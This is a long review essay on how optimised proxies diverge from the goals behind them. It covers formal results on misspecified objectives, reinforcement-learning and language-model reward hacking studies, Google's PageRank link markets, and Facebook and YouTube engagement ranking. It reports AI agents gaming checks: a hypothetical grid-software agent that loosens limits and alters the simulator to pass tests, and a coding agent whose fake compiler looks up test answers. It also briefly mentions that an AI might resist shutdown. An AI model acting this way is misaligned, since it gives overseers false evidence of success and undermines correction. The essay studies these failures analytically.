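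A very capable robot that maximised an arbitrary objective would probably do far worse than the robot on the floor, because it would skilfully rearrange the world into a state that nobody wanted. Marklund and colleagues set a safety threshold between the value of that outcome and the contemporary value, and call anything below the threshold catastrophic. The threshold can be as high as the contemporary value, so a "catastrophe" in this formal sense may be only slightly worse than doing nothing.

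The main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy rewards few outages and good results in simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. The proxy score is excellent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout has gone up. An incompetent agent could not have done this, because nobody would have accepted its code.

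Marklund and colleagues prove that, to keep the expected result above the safety threshold, the objective must contain at least D/p bits of information about what the designer wants. D is a KL divergence that grows as arbitrary objectives become worse relative to the threshold. Each outcome has some probability, averaged over the environments a capable agent might face, that the agent could bring it about, and p is the highest of these probabilities. The designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the objective has to identify roughly 1/p good outcomes to make it reasonably likely that at least one is attainable.

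Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale where the best outcome scores 1, and an arbitrary objective achieves about 0.01. Then D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits. Each time a person judges which of two answers is better, the designer gets at most one bit, so the designer would need billions of such judgements. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far higher. They define an outcome as a complete record of everything the agent will observe, which might take terabytes to specify, and they think the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

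This bound assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. An agent that learned one blackout was bad would have no idea whether a blackout that started a minute later was bad too. Human wishes are much more regular, so Marklund and colleagues prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, but the rewards of different groups are still independent. In this version, p is the chance of attaining some outcome in the most attainable group.

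They argue that grouping will hardly help, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. This is doubtful for broad groups. An agent may have almost no chance of producing one exact year of grid records but an excellent chance of producing some year without a blackout. If p for such a group were 0.5, the bound in the example above would drop from 2.3 billion bits to about 5. But the years without a blackout are not all equally good, because the agent could prevent blackouts in ways the operator would hate. The size of the bound depends on whether there are broad, easily attainable groups of outcomes that people value about equally, and we cannot determine that from the theorem.

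The agent in the model also cannot use what it learns about the world to correct its objective, although a very capable system would surely learn a lot about what people want. Marklund and colleagues suggest continual learning of preferences as a possible remedy. Finally, the agent is a perfect maximiser, while they acknowledge that a deployed system with frozen parameters does not explicitly maximise anything. Whether trained models behave like maximisers is a separate question.

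A weaker optimiser can do better with the same kind of proxy, a result Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy combined with some positive amount of optimisation pressure beats the contemporary value. They limit the pressure with a KL penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies, much like the penalty in language-model training. The result requires only that some of those policies might turn out better than others.

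The proof uses a proxy made of a small fraction of the true reward plus a lot of random noise. A little pressure shifts the agent towards policies with higher proxy scores, which are slightly better on average. Where both theorems apply, the same proxy can help a restrained agent and lead a fully capable one to catastrophe. But Goldilocks' Law only establishes that a suitable proxy and amount of pressure exist. A designer can't use it to find that amount or to check whether an existing proxy has one, and the gain could be tiny.

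### Larger agents in four simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested directly whether more capable agents do worse on the designer's goal. They used four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. Each simulation had a true reward, which represented the designer's goal. They trained agents by reinforcement learning on nine flawed proxies and measured how well the agents did on the true reward.

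They varied capability mainly through the size of the agents' neural networks, which differed by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. In some simulations they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agents' actions or the accuracy of their observations. Longer training is closer to what the previous section called optimisation pressure, while the other changes affect what an agent can notice and do.

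The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of those, it fell suddenly once the network reached a certain size, because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call such a switch a phase transition.

In one traffic simulation, the goal was short commutes and the proxy was a high average speed. Agents with small neural networks let the automated cars merge onto a highway, which briefly slowed the traffic there. Agents with larger networks stopped the automated cars on the ramp. Most cars were already on the highway and could drive faster, so the average speed rose. But the passengers on the ramp never reached their destinations, and the average commute became much longer.

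Proxies that left something out seem to have failed more often than those that only got the weights wrong. Of the four proxies that included everything in the true reward but weighted it wrongly, only one failed. The other five replaced or ignored part of the goal, or measured it on only part of the road, and four of them failed. This fits the omitted-features theorem, but Pan and colleagues chose the proxies themselves, and nine are too few to estimate how often proxies fail in general.

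Riverraid provides a counterexample. One proxy rewarded the agent for keeping its plane in the air as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's ordinary score. Larger agents flew more skilfully, shot less and survived much longer. They also scored more, because the game awards points for passing checkpoints. The proxy ignored the score, but a high score came with good flying. (Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, which earned a high proxy reward without any flying at all.)

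Different kinds of growth in capability can also affect the same proxy differently. Another Riverraid proxy put too little weight on smooth movement. Pan and colleagues do not count it among the five failures, and larger networks apparently did not lower the true reward. But when an agent was trained for longer, the true reward first rose and then fell. In the traffic simulation, more precise actions lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

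Some of the failures depend on whose goal we consider. Larger agents in the COVID-19 simulation imposed restrictions earlier, which kept hospital use and average restrictions low. They failed only because the true reward included a political penalty for imposing strict rules before people could see many infections. Larger agents in the diabetes simulation lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. A patient who wanted the safest treatment would have preferred them, but they failed a patient who wanted the lowest total cost, including emergency visits.

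The proxies and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the cases that Pan and colleagues checked, so a positive correlation did not rule out failure. The exception was the merging example, their most striking case, where the correlation was negative. That example is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a good proxy can suddenly turn bad.

### Newer tests with language models

Recent experiments suggest that larger language models often do better on the intended goal, even when the reward is badly flawed. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. One reward depended only on the answer's form and strongly favoured refusals. A much larger model classed 42.6% of the 2-billion-parameter model's answers as reward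 hacking, compared with 18.3% of the 32-billion-parameter model's.

After training on the flawed reward, even the 32-billion-parameter model gave worse answers than before in 54.9% of comparisons. When Yao and colleagues added to the reward a check against reference answers, training improved average quality at every size. Improving the reward helped more than making the model sixteen times larger. The smallest model gained 0.21 points on a ten-point scale with the better reward, while the largest lost 0.64 points with the flawed one.

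The results also depended on the training algorithm. In a more extreme test, Yao and colleagues rewarded a single exact refusal phrase and penalised every other answer. With one algorithm, the rate of reward hacking fell from 67.2% to 45.5% as models grew from 2 billion to 8 billion parameters. With another, it stayed at 67–68%, and the share of harmless questions on which training made the answers worse rose from 79.5% to 86.1%. This reward was a poor proxy from the start, so the test shows only how models of different sizes exploit a poor proxy.

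*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written instructions required. Almost all agents did nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but the stronger models did much better on the hidden ones, so greater capability brought results closer to what the user wanted.

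The size of the task had the opposite effect. The visible pass rate exceeded the hidden one by at most 21 percentage points on tasks of less than 10,000 lines of code, but by as much as 100 points on tasks of more than 25,000 lines. Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, and in one case it clearly was: an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the tests. But an agent that tried to make the parts work together and failed would also produce a gap. If people give more capable agents larger tasks, the two effects could cancel out, and *SpecBench* does not measure which is stronger in practice.

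Some evidence does point to capability as a cause of reward hacking. In the coding environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), reward hacking appeared only in models that were above a certain size and that showed, when questioned, a measurable grasp of how the automatic checker worked. A model that cannot predict what a checker will accept can hardly plan to exploit it. This result resembles the thresholds that Pan and colleagues found, although it comes from a single environment.

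Two other studies help separate the effects of training from the effects of size. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a set of small grid games into text. The agents could see one reward, while a hidden reward measured what the designers wanted. Further training on the visible reward widened the gap between the two rewards at every size from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Çağatan and Zhao think the models were already competent enough to find a decent strategy quickly, and so settled on it before discovering the safe one.

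*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, V3 exploited the tests in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Size cannot explain the difference, since the two share a base model. *EvalSafetyGap* does not draw general conclusions about the effect of scale from comparisons between different models, because the models also differ in training and in their opportunities to cheat.

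Without further training, the more capable models in the grid games sometimes did better on the designers' goal. One game rewards a boat for moving onto arrow tiles, but the designers want it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two cells to collect the same reward repeatedly, and scored 12.7 on the hidden measure of the designers' goal. Qwen3-235B-Thinking inferred the intended task from the grid's layout and completed laps, scoring 48.4. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which does not reason at length before acting, scored −9.1, or 22.0 when Çağatan and Zhao explicitly told it to complete laps.

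In these tests, more capable systems do not consistently do worse on the goal. Larger models are often better at working out what the designer wanted, but they are also better at finding exploits, and a flawed reward can favour the exploits. The small agents in the work of Pan and colleagues learned about traffic and medicine only through the reward. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people want, which may explain why size more often helps them.

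### Updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the proxy as the world changes. They define a feature's sensitivity as the gain in the goal from a small increase in that feature, divided by the resources that increase requires. At each review, the person puts the most sensitive features into the proxy. For a while, the robot can then only move resources from less valuable uses to more valuable ones. The goal keeps rising as long as the next review comes before that stops being true.

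In Neth's example, suppose that a robot pursuing happiness as its proxy has reached 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty. A small amount of resources now produces four times as much beauty as happiness. If the person changes the proxy to beauty, the robot moves back towards the best state, which is about 3.3 units of each. It would go past that point if nobody intervened, so the person must review the proxy again before then.

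This works only if the robot is efficient, meaning that it never gives up more of an omitted feature than it needs to. If it might destroy a lot of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The robot must also change the world only slightly between reviews. If a more capable system works ten times faster, people need to review its proxy ten times as often.

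The result is even stronger if the robot can leave every feature outside the proxy unchanged. The person then always puts the most and least sensitive features in the proxy, so the robot moves resources from where they matter least to where they matter most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this eventually reaches the best possible state, given Compactness and some conditions on the shapes of the goal and the cost.

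Neth doubts that people could ever meet these requirements. Different features belong in the proxy at different times, so people would need to be able to measure all of them. To calculate the sensitivities, they would also need to know how each feature affects the goal. But people generally use proxies because they cannot measure these things. A robot would also have difficulty holding a feature constant if nobody can measure it.

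These objections apply to the guarantee more than to the general idea. Neth agrees that changing a proxy sometimes prevents failure, and mentions requiring good results on several proxies at once. For instance, a department could add an outside assessment of its best papers to its publication count. But if all the proxies leave out an important feature, the original problem remains.

### Stopping when results get worse

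Neth suggests pursuing the best available proxy, stopping when things start to get worse, and then looking for a better one. This approach is less demanding because it requires knowing only whether the goal is rising or falling, not measuring it precisely or identifying the neglected feature. It cannot guarantee an improvement, since the goal may start to fall immediately, but it should keep the losses small.

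It may be hard to tell even whether things are getting better or worse. The harm may take years to appear, by which time the proxy has been pushed much further. If things do get worse, a natural disaster or a hostile rival could be the cause, and the proxy might even be limiting the damage. An institution may also have legal or other reasons to keep pursuing the proxy after everyone has noticed the problem. An AI system might resist being switched off, although Neth thinks this is probably easier to solve than finding the ideal proxy for every situation.

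The sudden drops that Pan and colleagues found make it even harder to stop in time. Results from small agents improved steadily, with no sign that a slightly larger one would block the ramp. Pan and colleagues tried to detect such changes automatically by comparing an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent, but every detector they tried did poorly on at least one task, sometimes no better than chance. Developers who plan to stop when results get worse would therefore need to test each larger system on the goal itself before using it widely.

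Stopping too soon is also a risk, because the true reward can recover after a decline. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which a model generates many answers and a proxy selects among them. In some cases, the true reward fell or stayed flat as the number of answers grew, then rose sharply with still more answers. A developer can safely check for such a recovery in a laboratory by generating more answers, but checking for one in a system that already controls a city's traffic would mean letting it continue while commutes get longer.

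## How people adapt to what a large system rewards

In the simulations above, only the trained agent responded to the proxy. A search engine or social network with a large audience gives many other people a reason to respond to its proxy too. Website owners who learn that links raise a page's rank can get more links, so the search engine's rules soon change the web it ranks.

Suppose a shop could reach the top of a search engine's results by spending $500 on links, and each extra visitor is worth one cent. On a small search engine, the top spot would bring 2,000 more visitors, worth $20, so the shop doesn't buy the links. On a large one, it would bring 2 million more, worth $20,000, so buying them makes sense. Both search engines could run the same program equally well, but only the large one gives people a reason to change the links it measures. Greater reach can therefore make a proxy fail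 even if optimisation pressure and capability stay the same.

### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For instance, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

In ordinary machine learning, developers adjust a model's settings, θ, to minimise its average error on data from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises once the model is in use with settings θ, and define its performative risk as

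PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z ~ D(θ).

Z is a single case, such as one viewer and whether they clicked. The function ℓ gives the model's error on that case, and E is the average over all cases. θ appears twice because adjusting the model changes both its predictions and the behaviour it has to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin as their worked example, but the same thing can happen with a cookery video. Suppose that, without any promotion, 70% of keen cooks would click on the video, as would 30% of an equal number of other viewers. The site shows the video more prominently to people it expects to click. For every 10 points that a group's predicted click rate is above or below the overall average of 50%, its actual rate ends up 2 points higher or lower than it would have been without promotion. If the site predicts 70% for the cooks, 74% of them click. It retrains its model and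 predicts 74%, and now 74.8% click. With further retraining, both rates settle at 75%, so the prediction is correct. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. The site can't tell from its data that its own promotion added 5 of those 75 points.

A different prediction would have an even lower performative risk. If the site predicts 83% for the cooks, only 77% of them click, but the average squared error over both groups falls slightly, from 0.188 to 0.183. The exaggerated prediction makes people's behaviour more lopsided, and lopsided behaviour is easier to predict. In *Performative Prediction*, a later survey with the same main title, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this steering. They contrast it with learning, in which the model fits people's behaviour as it already is.

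In the example, each round of retraining closes four-fifths of the remaining gap. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles in this way if the error function is suitably curved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If the data respond too strongly, retraining may never settle.

How strongly people respond to a system depends partly on its reach. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an economic forecast published with enough authority would change the economy it described. In their example, when a traffic service with millions of users predicts that a road will be clear, drivers fill it, but the same prediction from a small competitor would hardly affect traffic.

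Performative power measures a firm's influence over its participants as the largest average change in their data that the firm could cause by any action open to it. A firm with no performative power cannot change people's behaviour. In one simple model, a monopoly has the most, and competition between two firms with perfectly interchangeable services reduces it to zero. Such power can also come from sources other than size. The rat bounty changed people's behaviour in a single city because it paid cash.

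Performative risk measures a firm's prediction error, not what people want. If the cooks enjoyed the extra videos, they benefited from the steering. To show that adaptation has made a proxy a poor guide to the goal, we need separate evidence about the goal.

### PageRank and the market for links

Google began as a research project at Stanford. Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, described it in 1998. Search engines that matched keywords were returning too much junk, so Brin and Page borrowed an idea from academic citations and treated each link to a page as a recommendation. The PageRank of page A (PR now stands for PageRank) is

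PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ)].

T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A, C is the number of links on each of them, and d is usually 0.85. A page therefore passes on 85% of its score, divided equally among the pages it links to. If a page has a score of 10, each of its links is worth 1.7 if it has five links and 0.085 if it has a hundred. Brin and Page also explain the score through a "random surfer" who clicks on one link after another, occasionally gets bored and starts again on a random page. The surfer visits pages with a high PageRank more often.

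Searchers wanted to find useful pages, and links were the proxy for usefulness. A companion paper, *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), presents PageRank as a way to measure "the human interest and attention" that pages receive.

Brin and Page noted that many companies already specialised in manipulating search engines for profit. They said this happened because anyone could publish anything on the web and search engines had enormous influence over where visitors went. But they thought one variation of PageRank could make it "nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system".

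The basic formula is easy to manipulate. Every page has a score of at least 0.15, even if nothing links to it. Someone who creates a thousand empty pages, each with a single link to the same shop, adds 127.5 to the shop's score, 75 times as much as the link worth 1.7. In the variation, the bored surfer always starts again from a chosen page or group of pages. If no trail of links leads from the chosen pages to the empty ones, the empty pages score zero and add nothing to the shop's score.

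However, neither version accounts for why a site links to a page, so a shop that pays a respected site for a link gets the same benefit as a shop that earned one.

By 2002, a broker called Search King was selling such links. According to Samson's summary of the lawsuit that followed, *Search King, Inc. v. Google Technology, Inc*, the company placed its clients' advertisements and links on sites that ranked highly on Google. Google lowered Search King's PageRank, arguing that the trade undermined the integrity of the system. InternetNews' *Search engine marketer ad network sues Google* reports that Search King based its advertising sales on the PageRank of the sites in its network. Bob Massa, its chief executive, said that the company's own score fell from seven to four within 30 days of launching the service. Google admitted that it had lowered the score deliberately, but in January 2003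 a federal court in Oklahoma refused to order it to restore the old score, reasoning that a PageRank is an opinion, which the First Amendment protects.

Google has been repairing the proxy ever since, largely by deciding which links should count. In *A reminder about selling links that pass PageRank* (2013), it warned that sites that sold links would lose its trust. It later put more effort into cancelling the benefit of such links automatically. *A reminder on qualifying links and our link spam update* (2021) announced better detection in many languages, and *December 22 link spam update* (2022) announced the use of an AI system called SpamBrain to neutralise bought and sold links. Google allows paid links for advertising if the site owner adds a tag so that Google does not treat them as recommendations.

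Google's current rules also cover many ways of exploiting a good reputation, such as hosting a page about the "best casinos" on a medical site or putting gambling pages at the web address of a former elementary school. The rules prohibit publishing large numbers of low-value pages to manipulate rankings, whether or not AI wrote them. In May 2026, Google clarified that its spam rules also apply to attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers in its search results (PPC Land, *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*). *Google Rolls Out September 2026 Spam Update Globally* (Southern, 2026) reports another worldwide update.

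The repairs can cause disputes because a demoted site loses visitors. On 30 August 2026, Google stopped applying some manual demotions to results for users in the European Union and three neighbouring countries. *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the change as an attempt to settle a case under the Digital Markets Act. In those countries, Google may instead rank the casino page separately from the medical site that hosts it, so that the page competes with other casino pages on its own merits.

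The evidence for web search is uneven across the four questions. Links were probably a good proxy at first. Brin and Page reported that PageRank matched people's sense of which pages were important, though they were judging their own system. Reach certainly grew, from about 1,500 queries a day received by an early search engine in the spring of 1994 to about 20 million claimed by AltaVista in late 1997.

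There is also good evidence that Google's reach created the market for links. Search King could charge for PageRank only because so many people used Google. But none of this establishes that searchers got worse results than in 1998. We can tell from two decades of rules and updates that people kept trying to manipulate the ranking and that Google thought it worth resisting them, but not how often they succeeded or whether Google's repairs kept up.

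### How an engagement score works

A social network can't directly observe whether a post will be worth a user's time, so it predicts what the user will do with it. For each post, a program estimates the probability of each possible action, multiplies it by a number of points and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reaction) + w₃ × P(comment) + …

The posts with the highest scores go to the top of the feed. Better predictions make the score a more accurate forecast of users' actions, but they can't correct the weights, which are someone's judgement of how much each action is worth.

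In early 2018, Facebook adopted a score that it called "meaningful social interactions". Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on internal documents, gives the main weights for the first half of that year:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without any text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least about five words. The company could then adjust the total for how close the people were, multiplying it by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers.

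Suppose 100 people see a friend's holiday photo, and it earns 50 points from 20 likes and one significant comment. Another 100 people see a political argument, which gets five likes, six angry reactions and four significant comments. Fewer people responded, but the argument earns 155 points. If everyone involved is a stranger, the multiplier reduces this to 46.5, just below the photo's score. If they belong to the same group, the argument scores 77.5, which is still higher than the photo's score.

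### Why Facebook changed its feed

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that product teams would focus on helping people interact more with friends and family instead of helping them find relevant content. Research suggested that talking to people you care about is better for well-being than passively watching videos. He presented the change as a sacrifice and expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

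In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* report, Hagey and Horwitz found a second motive in the company's internal documents. Staff feared that users might eventually leave, because comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017 and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. A data scientist later wrote that the teams who studied the decline "never really figured out why".

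Because of these two motives, the weights in Facebook's proxy reflected both what users valued and what would keep them active. Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. Who responded mattered more to them than how, and many cared little about having their posts reshared. The company also drew on experiments that tested how many more posts people would write if they received extra likes or comments. According to the documents that Metz describes, staff put the first version together in just over a month.

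There were several steps between the score and well-being. Points stood in for meaningful interactions, which in turn stood in for well-being. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* points out that researchers had inferred the second link from earlier work on active and passive use of social media, and that Facebook never published an evaluation of whether the change improved well-being. (Facebook and Google both help to fund Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation.)

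The change had some benefits. Posts from close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. The change also slowed the fall in comments, and the number of daily Facebook users mostly improved. Hagey and Horwitz report that people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but a 2019 internal note quoted by Metz lists time spent looking at the feed among the things that had increased.

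By the summer of 2018, however, many users were telling Facebook in surveys that their feeds had got worse. Outrage may not have been the only reason, because the new ranking had also pushed down professional videos, which some people presumably liked. In India, the new ranking reduced daily use on Android phones, and staff found that they could make up for this by recommending more video. By the end of September, Facebook was using a mixture of the new score and video in 11 countries.

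### What publishers and parties did

In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that divisive material was spreading best. One BuzzFeed post, about things that white people are "guilty of saying", had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race or criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it. Articles about animals and self-care had trouble getting attention. Peretti's staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Peretti had a commercial reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But when Facebook's researchers examined 13 other popular publishers and domains, they also found that links with more negative comments got more clicks.

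Political parties in several countries told Facebook that they had adapted too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid such attacks but "you use what works". Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

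These reports are direct evidence of adaptation, though the parties that made them might have preferred to blame an algorithm for their own choices. Insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% over 15 months. That rise is harder to interpret because the period began with the 2017 clashes over Catalan independence, which would have made people angrier anyway.

A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the company had run three tests of the new score on some users before launch. Such tests can show how people respond when a program reorders existing posts. They probably can't show how publishers will respond, because few publishers would change what they write to please a small part of their audience. Publishers have a good reason to change once the score determines what almost everyone sees.

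### When the most active users have extreme views

A popularity score can favour extreme material even when publishers don't adapt. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, model a platform that ranks news items by popularity, where a click adds 1 and a "highlight", such as a like or share, adds η. The items scatter around the truth, so extreme items are usually less accurate than moderate ones.

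People in the model prefer to click on items that fit their views and are more likely to click on items that rank higher. They highlight only items close to what they already believe, and people with extreme views are more likely to highlight items.

In a simple example, 80 moderates click on one article and 20 people with extreme views click on another. If 5% of the moderates and 60% of the others highlight what they read, the articles receive 4 and 12 highlights. Counting each click as 1 and each highlight as η, their popularity scores are 80 + 4η and 20 + 12η. The moderate article leads by 84 to 32 when η = 1, the two tie when η = 7.5, and the extreme article leads by 380 to 200 when η = 30. The extreme article then moves up the ranking and attracts more clicks, including some from moderates.

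Germano and colleagues prove that a higher η increases engagement but also polarisation, and makes the news people read less accurate. So a platform that wants engagement will usually set η higher than is good for its users' understanding of the world. They propose a small tax on each highlight to give the platform a reason to lower η. Ranking items separately for people with similar views also increases engagement and polarisation in the model, but has little effect on accuracy.

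They treat Facebook's change as an increase in η and compare survey answers from before and after. In Italy and the United States, people who relied on the internet, and Facebook in particular, for political news became more likely than others to report extreme positions. They also became more hostile towards the other side.

This comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Italy held a general election in March 2018, just after the change, and people who follow politics online may have reacted to the election differently from those who don't. Randomised experiments on Facebook's feed in 2020 found no comparable effect on attitudes. Germano and colleagues attribute this partly to the experiments' short duration and the small share of users who took part.

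In the model, the articles stay the same, and the trouble comes from a badly chosen weight combined with feedback from the ranking to people's clicks. This mechanism doesn't depend on the size of the audience, so a website with a few hundred readers could have the same problem.

### Fixes that Facebook made and refused

Before Facebook began counting reactions five times as much as likes, an employee asked whether the change would fill the feed with controversial posts, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of a *Washington Post* investigation. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news.

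Facebook demoted harmful posts by cutting their scores in half. This was enough for most posts, but a few had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion still put them at the top of the feed. Heavy tails like this one also cause trouble in reward models.

Data scientists also looked at the part of the score for "downstream" interactions, which raised a post's rank if the program predicted that people would keep sharing and commenting on it as it spread. In early tests on political and health information, reducing this part of the score helped to limit false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed extending it. According to her notes, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions, the score that was supposed to serve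 well-being.

Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction in stages, to 1.5 points and then, in a plan for October 2020, to zero. Afterwards, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. According to one of the documents, they were just as active as before, so rewarding anger for years had apparently been unnecessary.

Facebook rejected the idea that its ranking had divided the world. A spokesperson told Fox Business, in *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades, long before Facebook existed, and that meaningful engagement with friends and family was better for people's well-being than the alternative. The spokeswoman who talked to Metz said the change was less dramatic than it sounded, because Facebook had always counted likes, comments and shares. Lars Backstrom,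 a vice president of engineering, told the *Wall Street Journal* that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to deal with this.

The point about long-running divisions is a good argument against blaming Facebook for polarisation in general, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint that the new score rewarded posts users would have been better off without.

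### What growth had to do with it

The score met the company's goal of more activity through most of 2018, but early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for it was no longer an effective way to increase visits. For users' well-being, the posts from close friends were an early gain, but many users were complaining within months. Without a published evaluation, we can't tell whether well-being rose and then fell, fell from the start or hardly changed.

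Facebook already had an enormous audience when it changed the proxy in 2018. The growth that matters is in how many users the new proxy affected, as Facebook went from testing it on some users to launching it for almost everyone. Over the following months, publishers and political parties learned what the score rewarded. What they reported is good evidence that this expansion made the posts worse.

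But part of the problem existed from the start. An employee could predict the trouble with reactions from the weights alone, and changing one weight reduced the amount of harmful content users saw. That fits the model of Germano and colleagues, in which a bad weight does damage at any scale. The documents support both explanations but don't show how much of the harm came from each. To separate them, Facebook would have needed to compare old posts under the new ranking with posts people wrote after adapting to it.

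### YouTube's changes of target

YouTube has changed its proxy more than once. If a site ranks videos by clicks, a tempting title is enough to rank well, even if viewers leave after a few seconds. Ranking by watch time removes most of that reward, but hours that viewers later regret count as much as any others. Asking viewers whether they were satisfied can reveal some of that regret among those who answer.

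According to Partnership on AI, YouTube was trying between 2012 and 2016 to reach a billion hours of watch time a day. It put some limits on how it pursued this target. It suppressed clickbait, and around 2015 it began adding measures of "user satisfaction" and "social responsibility" to its ranking. When Partnership on AI wrote this, YouTube had not explained exactly what these measured, so outsiders could not judge how well they worked.

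It is hard to say whether growth made YouTube's earlier proxies worse. A misleading title can fool a viewer on a site of any size. A bigger audience gives video makers more reason to write one, as it gave shops more reason to buy links, but Partnership on AI gives no figures on whether such titles became more common as YouTube grew. YouTube is a clear example of a company repairing its proxies, but weak evidence that they worked at small scale and failed at large scale.

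When YouTube began to penalise clickbait, engagement fell, but it recovered within a few months as people looked for videos they found more satisfying. A manager who judged the penalty by its first few weeks would have wrongly concluded that viewers wanted the clickbait back.

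## What experiments on engagement-ranked feeds have found

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the influential argument in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a click-maximising feed algorithm will both find items people like and change their preferences so that their clicks become easier to predict. He argued that people with more extreme political opinions are more predictable, so the algorithm will push users towards the extremes. He listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

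An algorithm's incentive to change its users depends on how many future clicks it takes into account. Suppose a viewer clicks on 50% of moderate videos and 40% of extreme ones, but would click on 70% of extreme videos after being offered ten of them. An algorithm that maximises only the next click keeps offering moderate videos and gets 50 clicks from 100 recommendations. One that maximises total clicks offers extreme videos from the start and gets 67 clicks (4 from the first ten recommendations and 63 from the other 90). *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) makes this argument about systems trained over long horizons and supports it with simulated users.

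If the viewer would have clicked on 60% of extreme videos all along, even the algorithm that maximises only the next click would show only extreme videos, although it has no incentive to change anyone's preferences. A feed full of extreme videos is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has such an incentive.

Other parts of Russell's claim are easier to test: whether engagement-ranked feeds differ from what users want, whether they harm users or politics, and whether they change users in lasting ways.

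### What people engage with and what they say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2023 survey of 806 American users of Twitter, now X. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants rated all of these tweets in random order and said for each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

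Overall, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets to chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much ratings typically vary). If ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet from the algorithm would be rated higher than about 52% of the chronological ones, where 50% would mean no difference. But participants liked the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 SD.

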